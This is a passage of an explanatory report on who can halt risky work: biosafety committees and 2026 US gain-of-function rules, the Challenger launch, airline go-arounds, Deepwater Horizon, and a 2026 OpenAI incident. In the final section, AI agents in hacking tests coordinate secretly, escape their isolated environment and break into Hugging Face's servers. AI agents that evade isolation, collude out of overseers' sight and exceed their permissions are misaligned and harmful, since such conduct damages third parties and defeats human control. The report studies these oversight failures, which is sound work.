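Fouchier argued in the journal *mBio* in 2015 that the infection rate came from laboratories with weaker precautions and different organisms, and that his own staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs and extra layers of protection. He calculated that an accident that led to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

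The first estimate is rough because it applies an average from many kinds of laboratory to a few specialised ones. The second, Fouchier's, is not credible as a forecast because it multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards as if they were independent, although a careless supervisor or a badly written procedure can weaken all of them at once. Each step of his calculation can still look reasonable to someone who knows the laboratory and trusts the people in it. Almost any committee would refuse permission at a risk of 2%, and any committee would readily grant it at Fouchier's figure, so the decision depends mostly on whose estimate the members believe.

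Some critics therefore want people outside the field to make the decision. Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained to Undark of "a group of insiders" who try to make policies that don't hinder research. Universities also have a stake, because they receive overhead payments with each grant and share in the prestige of a famous paper. The NIH guidelines exclude committee members with a financial interest in a project from reviewing it, but members employed by the university still work for an institution that benefits.

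Virologists reply that outsiders make harmful mistakes. Seema Lakdawala told Undark that in 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought the police to her laboratory to confiscate weakened flu viruses, which they had wrongly classed as select agents. The university said it had followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala said she now avoids some work that may matter for public health. Nobody counts the experiments that scientists never propose, so research lost in this way will always be harder to document than accidents.

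### How well the committees have worked

Nobody has published a reliable count of how often biosafety committees refuse or halt dangerous work. The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes in 2004. It reported that many sent nothing useful and that some had hardly ever met. As a campaign group, it was looking for failures, but its records requests also revealed the Texas A&M infection, which the university's own oversight had failed to get reported.

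In a later incident at Kawaoka's laboratory, in December 2019, an air hose came loose from the protective hood of a trainee working with ferrets and a laboratory-made H5N1 virus. Alison Young reported in *USA Today* in 2023 that the university quarantined the trainee, ended the quarantine after its own employees decided that she had not been exposed, and did not tell NIH until February 2020. The trainee did not fall ill, but the guidelines require immediate notice of even a potential exposure at this level of containment.

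In 2022 scientists at Boston University tested a covid virus that combined features of the original strain and the later omicron variant. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had both approved the work. *COVID research transparency* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) reports that NIH, the funder, nevertheless rebuked the university for not seeking the government's permission. The article also points out that the virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain. However, the virus was more lethal than omicron. Whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which strain they compared it with, and a local committee had no official answer about which to use.

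In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar vagueness at the federal level. Funders were supposed to refer proposals for special review if they could "reasonably" expect the work to create a dangerous pathogen, but the health department had no clear standard for what that meant, so each funder had to decide. In 2017 the office had also found that the select agent programme was not fully independent, because the agencies that run it own some of the laboratories it inspects.

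Another audit that month, by the health department's inspector general, covered a grant that included a stop rule. NIH had been funding EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH and EcoHealth agreed that the researchers would stop and notify NIH immediately if an engineered coronavirus grew more than ten times as well as the original, a limit that EcoHealth's president had proposed.

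NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported one experiment immediately and had not. EcoHealth answered that it had included the data in its 2018 annual report, and disputed that the results crossed the limit. The inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively and that a later progress report had arrived almost two years late. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes covid to have started the pandemic. As a stop rule, though, the limit had the defect that Boulding, Morgan and Staelin observed in executives who set their own stop rules. It also left the grant holder to measure the result and decide whether to report it.

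Outsiders can now check the committees more easily. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page tells institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting since 1 June 2025 on a public website. Readers can use the minutes to see whether members questioned a project or approved it without discussion, but they can't learn from them about a danger that nobody mentioned to the committee.

### US rules in late 2026

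A stricter federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function". The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

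The suspension lasted throughout the delay. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier US policies required extra review for such work and relied on lists, but the ban applies to any pathogen. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the research's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules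 On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Under the U.S. Government policy, if an experiment already under way may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, its lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Someone with a stake in the experiment therefore still makes the first judgement, as happened at Penn, where the researchers did not follow a similar rule. The threat of punishment may make scientists more careful, or it may make them reluctant to look closely at a borderline result.

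The policy tries to counter this with audits. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project might be dangerous, and each year a new federal review body may check a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers. This addresses the problem McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found in banks, where staff kept loans out of the category that required someone else's involvement. But the audits cover what scientists declare in their proposals. Once a project has funding, a committee at its own institution checks it, and is required to do so only once a year.

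The federal review body is supposed to consist of experts and officials without conflicts of interest, and to review each proposal within 90 days where practicable. It makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. A bill sponsored by Senator Rand Paul, which passed a Senate committee in 2024, would have required approval from an independent board, with members appointed by the president, before the government could fund such research. Three biosafety specialists objected that the board would be open to political pressure, which is a fair concern about any body whose members are appointed by one politician.

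According to the July policy, ending this research at all US institutions, including privately funded ones, would take a new law. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The suspension continues at each agency until the guidance and the review system are in place. In September 2026, NIH still listed its affected projects as paused.

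NIH is also replacing the guidelines that biosafety committees follow. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to extend them from engineered genes to all biomedical laboratory research with hazardous organisms and toxins, and to keep enforcement tied to funding. Under the main changes summarized in NIH (2026), a single committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments, which would leave the full committee more time for dangerous ones. Institutions would have to post all incident reports online, which the public now has to request. The summary mentions no new power for a committee to suspend work. The consultation closed on 19 October, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the old guidelines will apply until at least the spring of 2027.

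## Stopping with minutes or hours left in spaceflight and airline landings

A biosafety committee can take weeks to review a proposal. NASA had less than a day between its contractor's warning about cold weather and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The crew of an airliner coming in too fast has about a minute. In both settings, people with the power to stop the launch or landing knew of the problem in time to do so.

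### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments by the contractor Morton Thiokol, helped launch the shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. In December 1982 NASA put the joint in its most serious category, for parts whose failure could kill the crew, because it no longer counted on the second ring as a backup.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the night before the launch from testimony. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past a first ring than on any other launch. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared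 it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

A teleconference at 8:45 p.m. linked Thiokol in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting to launch until the rings reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

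Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disagreed. Soot had also passed a ring on a launch at 75°F, and two tests suggested that the rings would work at 30°F. He objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and said it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, deputy director of engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

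Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and its managers could have used it by repeating what they had just said. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that management had to decide, and asked Lund to swap his engineering hat for his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers.

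At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read a recommendation to launch. He said that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The shuttle took off at 11:38 the next morning. Hot gas burned through a booster joint, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

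| Who | Power over the launch | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson, Thiokol engineers | Could advise their managers | The whole argument |
| Lund, Kilminster and two other Thiokol managers | Could withhold the company's approval | The whole argument |
| Hardy, Marshall engineering | Could object | Thiokol's objection and its reversal |
| Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz | Could object or alert senior officials | The same, plus further protests from Thiokol's representative at Kennedy |
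| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Outside the launch chain, but could object | That Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it |
| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, senior shuttle officials, and Gene Thomas, launch director | Could halt the launch | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Reinartz decided not to alert Aldrich, although his own deputy had suggested it. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his level of management had settled the matter and that no rule required him to pass it on. Thomas told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but he had less reason than Mulloy to defend the seals.

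### From proving safety to proving danger

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. Boisjoly noticed it during the call. When NASA asked him to put numbers on his concern, he had none. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail in the cold, because five of the six joints of that type held on the flight that killed the crew.

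Whether a shuttle launches can depend on the burden of proof, even when everyone agrees about the evidence. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the evidence can only place the risk of disaster somewhere between 1% and 30%. NASA would keep the shuttle on the ground if engineers had to show that the risk was below 1% before a launch, but would launch it if they had to show that the risk was above 50% to stop one.

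The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. Much of the discussion compared two flights on which soot had leaked, one cold and one warm. When investigators later plotted all 24 earlier flights, they found heat damage or leaks on all four of the coldest and on only three of the other twenty. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

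(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%.

This overstates the case a little, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known. But a default to stop would have given someone time to draw the chart. In an earlier call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. The rings might still have been too cold by then, but Mulloy's worry about April concerned a permanent limit, and NASA could have delayed one launch for a day without deciding whether to set one.

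The burden of proof shifted a second time on the morning of the launch. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that pieces could hit the vehicle's heat-resistant tiles. One of its vice-presidents testified that he told NASA the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal, and NASA's own engineers recommended going ahead. The ice did not cause the accident. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The launch poll that Rosenbacke and colleagues favour would at least have forced Rockwell to choose between "go" and "no-go".

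### Pressure or routine

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's comments had affected him much, and Mulloy said he had never told Thiokol to reconsider.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected pressure as the main explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), whose conclusions are the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had found damaged O-rings on earlier flights, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each judgement made it easier to accept slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By the night of the teleconference, Thiokol's engineers were contradicting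 their own earlier reasons for flying, and their case was weak by their usual standards.

The commission's evidence supports much of this. From July 1985, a formal constraint was supposed to block launches until someone had dealt with the O-ring problem, but Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row. Aldrich also found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office never received the reports an anomaly would have triggered.

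Routine explains less well why Thiokol's first answer was not enough. Lund and Boisjoly both said that being asked to prove danger was the opposite of normal practice. Routine and customer pressure are compatible explanations, because people who are used to a problem are hard to persuade that it has become an emergency, and a customer's annoyance makes persuading them harder.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If pressure was the cause, it would help to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. If routine was the cause, an independent official who had learned the same routine might also approve the launch. Hardy's case counts against relying on independence. He belonged to Marshall's engineering directorate, not Mulloy's booster project, and he still found Mulloy's reasoning convincing.

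### An authority outside the shuttle programme

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a repair problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. The board had concluded that NASA never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Its investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but instead found managers and engineers whose attitudes were overconfident and often bureaucratic.

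According to the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now, only the new authority could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in Warwick's report for Flightglobal. If the authority had existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself, and his project could not have decided that erosion was not an anomaly.

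NASA placed the authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, and a task group that reviewed the changes accepted this, according to SpaceRef. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center for independent tests and analysis. Over time the authority grew into a system covering all of the agency's major programmes. Under NASA's 2021 rules, separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health work alongside each programme, with funding that the programme does not control. If one of them disagrees with a programme manager, the dispute rises through both chains of command, if necessary to the head of NASA. The manager may go ahead in the meantime "at risk", but must inform the next level up. Anyone who will bear a safety risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also formally consent to it. In 1986 nobody told Challenger's crew about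 the ice, which would have made their emergency escape route slippery.

It is hard to tell how much safer this made the shuttle. NASA flew it 22 more times before retiring it in 2011, without losing another crew. But even at the earlier rate of two crews lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 67%.

NASA later put the burden of proof back where Lund had expected it. In August 2024 it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home from the space station without its two astronauts because it doubted the thrusters, although Boeing considered the capsule safe enough to carry the crew. The capsule landed intact in September, which does not make the decision wrong. NASA had eleven weeks to study the problem, though, and could bring the astronauts home on another spacecraft.

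A technical authority is probably most useful long before launch day, when it can refuse the third or fourth waiver and keep people from accepting a defect as routine. It can act on the evening before launch only if someone includes it in the call.

### Landing or going around

Airline pilots face a similar choice thousands of times a day, and flight recorders log what they do. An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the correct path at the right speed and rate of descent, with suitable thrust and its wheels and flaps in position. That height is typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable below it, most airlines require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft passes 1,000 feet about 85 seconds before it touches down.

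The authority to stop an airline landing is unusually clear. Either pilot can normally call a go-around, and it stays possible until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway. Yet *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that pilots abandoned only about 3% of those.

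The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) found the same 3% in American data from 2015 to 2018. Even when an approach was egregiously unstable, pilots went around only 16% of the time. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warned in August that the number of such landings was rising. AIN's *Go-arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) described the shortage of go-arounds as a decades-old problem.

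Most of these landings end well, and each safe one can make the next seem more acceptable, as undamaged flights did for the shuttle. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely, usually a hard landing or a tail scrape. Blajev and Curtis suggest that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. They appear to have multiplied the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of runway excursions (where an aircraft leaves the runway) that a go-around could have avoided. This is a rough upper estimate, since the 83% may not apply to other landing accidents.

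### Why pilots continue

Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. If a pilot had experienced both in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which one the pilot should describe. On a scale from 1 to 6, pilots describing a go-around rated the situation's riskiness at 4.2 on average, compared with 2.4 for those describing a landing.

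Fear of the company does not explain the difference. Among pilots randomly assigned to describe a landing, 4% said their airline reprimanded pilots for going around, while 45% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. They rated company pressure among the weakest influences on their decision and their own experience as the strongest. They also said they were very confident they could fly a go-around. Many considered their airline's criteria unrealistic and believed they could stabilize the approach at a lower altitude. Yet in hindsight they tended to agree that they should not have landed.

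Conversation in the cockpit seems to have mattered too. In the whole sample, 56% of the pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed also felt more pressure from colleagues and found it harder to challenge or be challenged.

These answers need some caution because the events had happened about three years earlier on average, and having gone around may make an approach seem more dangerous in memory. Random assignment determined which event a pilot described, not whether the pilot had gone around. Go-arounds were more common in wind shear, in poor visibility or on wet or icy runways, so pilots were partly distinguishing better moments to land from worse ones.

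Their managers had little idea of the scale of the problem. Of 128 managers in a separate survey, only 34 would estimate how often the industry's pilots went around from unstable approaches, and their average guess was 20%. More than a third did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. Pilots could reasonably conclude that they were not really expected to follow it.

### The risks of going around

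A go-around is itself demanding, since pilots must quickly add power, change the aircraft's configuration and often follow unexpected instructions from air traffic control. According to Blajev and Curtis, crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Loss of control is also more likely during a go-around than in other phases of flight.

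The American figures give an idea of what full compliance would involve. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 300 are unstable and pilots abandon nine of them. Pilots start roughly 70% of all go-arounds, and about a third of those follow unstable approaches, so the total number of go-arounds is around

9 / (0.7 × 1/3) ≈ 39.

If pilots abandoned all 300 unstable approaches, the total number of go-arounds would rise to about 330, more than eight times as many. At a rate of one in ten, the extra go-arounds would produce about 29 more potentially hazardous outcomes. Most would not be accidents, and pilots who expected to have to go around might fly fewer unstable approaches. But the British ratio compares unstable landings with stable ones, so it does not show that going around is always safer. A strict stop rule with badly chosen limits can cause false stops that are themselves dangerous.

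### Making the stop the normal outcome

Blajev and Curtis therefore want better criteria as well as greater compliance. They suggest letting crews relax some limits, within bounds the airline sets, if the crew agrees to do so before the descent. On a long, dry runway, for example, a crew might allow ten seconds to touch down instead of seven. Premium on Safety (2020) describes a related Flight Safety Foundation proposal to add a final check at 300 feet, from which most aircraft can still climb away safely.

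Other proposals make the decision depend less on judgement under stress. Blajev and Curtis rank automatic warnings of an unstable approach as possibly the most effective measure. They also want pilots to make certain calls on every approach. If pilots speak up only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to mention it. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, NASA took silence for agreement. In an example from AIN, the monitoring pilot calls "stable" or "unstable" at 500 feet, and the only correct reply to "unstable" is "go-around".

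The Civil Aviation Authority leaves the captain with final authority but expects a go-around when an approach is unstable. A crew that continues should be able to name a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around more dangerous. Busy airspace and the schedule are not normally good enough reasons. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts likewise requires a reason to continue.

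Airlines have had a default policy on paper for decades, and it has not been enough. An aircraft on approach keeps descending unless someone acts, just as the morning dose in Rennes went ahead because it was on the schedule. However, a couple of airlines told the Flight Safety Foundation that their pilots followed the policy almost 100% of the time. Those accounts were off the record, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between American carriers. Pilots have much the same power at each carrier, so training, management or culture must explain much of the variation, though the team did not establish which.

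In aviation, someone outside the cockpit can also halt a landing within seconds. Air traffic controllers start about 30% of go-arounds in the American data, most often because another aircraft is still on the runway. They can do this because they are already watching and an occupied runway is easy to recognize. They usually can't see whether the flaps are set or the engines are at the right thrust, so the pilots decide whether to go around for those reasons.

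### Workers who may stop a job

Many industrial companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a task that looks dangerous. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had it. On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew tested whether the well was properly sealed and found far too much pressure in the drill pipe. They accepted a colleague's theory that this was a harmless "bladder effect" and carried on. Less than two hours later the well blew out, killing eleven people.

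Fear may have played a part. The New York Times reported that in a survey on the rig a few weeks earlier, only about half the workers felt they could report risky actions without reprisal. But almost all the workers thought the rig's own leaders would act on safety concerns within their control. The crew that evening had also found an explanation that made stopping seem unnecessary, much as Thiokol's managers had.

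Since 2013, US offshore rules have required operators to let anyone stop work without fear of reprisal if there is an "imminent risk or danger". A designated person in charge decides whether work can restart and must record the decision in writing. The protection is valuable, but a worker who, like Boisjoly, has a concern without proof may doubt that a puzzling pressure reading counts as imminent danger.

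Research on ordinary worksites points to less dramatic obstacles to stopping. David Weber and colleagues took the title of a 2018 study in *Safety Science* from a worker's remark: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Jop Havinga and colleagues argued in the same journal in 2021 that workers seldom see a clear choice between stopping and continuing, and more often change how they do the job. That is often sensible and may remove the danger, but it can also resemble a pilot trying to rescue a bad approach at 300 feet.

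Handing these decisions to someone more independent would not by itself have provided a reason to stop. Thiokol's managers, the pilots and the rig's crew all had the power to stop, and most of them thought the situation did not call for it. None of these cases compares an independent decision-maker with an invested one under the same conditions, so they can't show that independence is unimportant. But when only minutes remain, it may matter more that everyone knows which readings require a stop, that continuing requires a stated reason, and that somebody checks afterwards whether the crew followed the rule.

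## OpenAI's missed stop and its training pause in 2026

On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI investigated an alert from a test of the company's models and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, AI agents in tests of the same kind broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI's staff had days to act, while a flight crew has a minute, but like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, they investigated a warning sign and carried on. The company then became much stricter and delayed its largest planned training run until late August.

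### Who decides on paper

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

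Like a data monitoring committee, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the framework gives it neither sole access to the evidence nor a route to a regulator. The board has binding power, but mainly to correct decisions others have already made, and the directors have to hear about a decision before they can reverse it.

The framework's stop rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself, so it can end the halt by writing that specification.

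Most reviews under the framework happen before a release. The framework also covers agents that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance. OpenAI can review a model partway through development if it expects severe risks at that stage. For sudden dangers, the advisory group can speed up its review while its chair coordinates with the leadership. But the framework doesn't specify who may halt a test that is already running, so an engineer on call at the weekend would get little guidance from it.

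### Whether the board's committee can stop a test

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit still controls it. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, agreed, on several conditions, not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". The committee can require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

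The committee can examine how OpenAI trains its models, because training is part of development, but it is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. One could argue that the power to block a finished product includes the lesser power to pause a run. A lawyer for the company could answer that the terms mention halting releases but nothing earlier. The difference mattered in 2026 because OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a power over releases alone would not have covered it.

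The committee may have broader rights than the announcement suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by critics of the restructuring from two advocacy groups, describes a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it covers. If the contract covers internal tests, the committee could have stopped one, provided someone had told it of a reason to.

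The best evidence of how the committee behaves comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

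So the committee does delay releases, perhaps more often by asking questions than by using its formal power. The company needs its approval at a final review before a release, so the committee can cause a delay by not being satisfied yet. The framework requires no comparable review before an ordinary internal test, and nothing in the published testimony suggests that the committee has ever stopped one. Kolter also doesn't say in his account which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up by agreeing to the delays.

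### From the first signs to the break-in

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in an environment cut off from the open internet. From May onwards, some of them used a shared internal service as an improvised message board, and some reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the following sequence of events, with times in UTC.

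| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. | The report records no halt. |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and found that agents were using the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After the shared service crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained an administrator's control of it. | They took the service offline and rebuilt it. |
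| 7 July | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. | Hacking tests resumed. The report does not name who approved this. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 pointed to unusual activity on internal accounts. | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | Evidence from both companies matched. | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely. |

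Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents nine days after it began. By Not For Private Gain's count, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had taken part in the attack.

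### Why the test went on

The decision of 27 June counts against the view that separation is enough. The incident responders who let the test continue worked for the same company as the researchers, but their job was to respond to alarms, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a personal stake in the test. They resemble George Hardy, the NASA engineer who accepted the case for launching Challenger even though he was outside the booster project.

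OpenAI has not published their reasons. One likely explanation is that the alert came from a hacking test, where activity that looks like hacking is normal. Tracing the alert to the test gave the responders an innocent explanation for it. Not For Private Gain quotes a Time article in which an employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This suggests that staff had also become used to such behaviour, much as shuttle engineers became used to damaged seals.

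The responders also seem to have had no rule that said which behaviour required a stop. OpenAI started to write down triggers for escalating a case only after the break-in. They include attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had already happened by 27 June. With such a list, the responders would not have had to decide for themselves how strange the behaviour was.

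Stopping would probably have been cheap. Suppose that pausing the test for a day would have cost $100,000, an invented figure. Investigating the break-in used at least $4 million of computing time, by the lowest estimate that Fortune's experts gave. If that were the only harm, a pause would have been worthwhile at any risk above

100,000 / 4,000,000 = 2.5%.

Adding the harm to Hugging Face would lower the threshold further. Although the responders could not have known these amounts, they could have known that a pause was small and reversible.

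A partial stop might also have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. If OpenAI had withdrawn them, many agents would have had much less reason to look for answers elsewhere, and the other 700 tasks could have continued. This is clear only in hindsight, but staff who think the only alternative to continuing is a full shutdown will hesitate more than they need to.

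### The restart on 7 July

The tests stopped for a few days in early July because the agents' activity had crashed the service they depended on. Nobody had needed to argue for this halt, and OpenAI only had to decide whether to restart the tests.

Staff treated the problem as a security fault. They closed the weak points they had found, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These steps were sensible, but they left open why agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated to take over an internal service, and whether they would try again. Under the safety case that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for restarts, someone would have had to answer those questions before the tests resumed.

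According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month earlier. As with Challenger, people lower down had discussed the warning sign, and those with more authority made their decision without knowing about it. The leaders might have restarted the tests anyway, but they could not weigh the most worrying fact, and an outside committee that relied on them for information could not have done so either.

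The agents' written reasoning contained further evidence. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but this did not stop the others. OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

### How long the stop took

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained administrator control of a group of its research computers.

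Shutting down the model behind most of the attack took longer still. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had ended, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. The company had not known where all the copies were, and its account mentions no one who opposed the shutdown.

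A large AI company may find it harder to confirm that an experiment has stopped than a doctor does to confirm that a cancelled injection was not given, because the company runs many experiments at once, on copies of a model that different teams may have started for different purposes. Discussions of stop authority tend to assume that an order to stop is carried out. OpenAI said in August that it was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, described in the list of posts on its *Safety* page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

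### The pause in training

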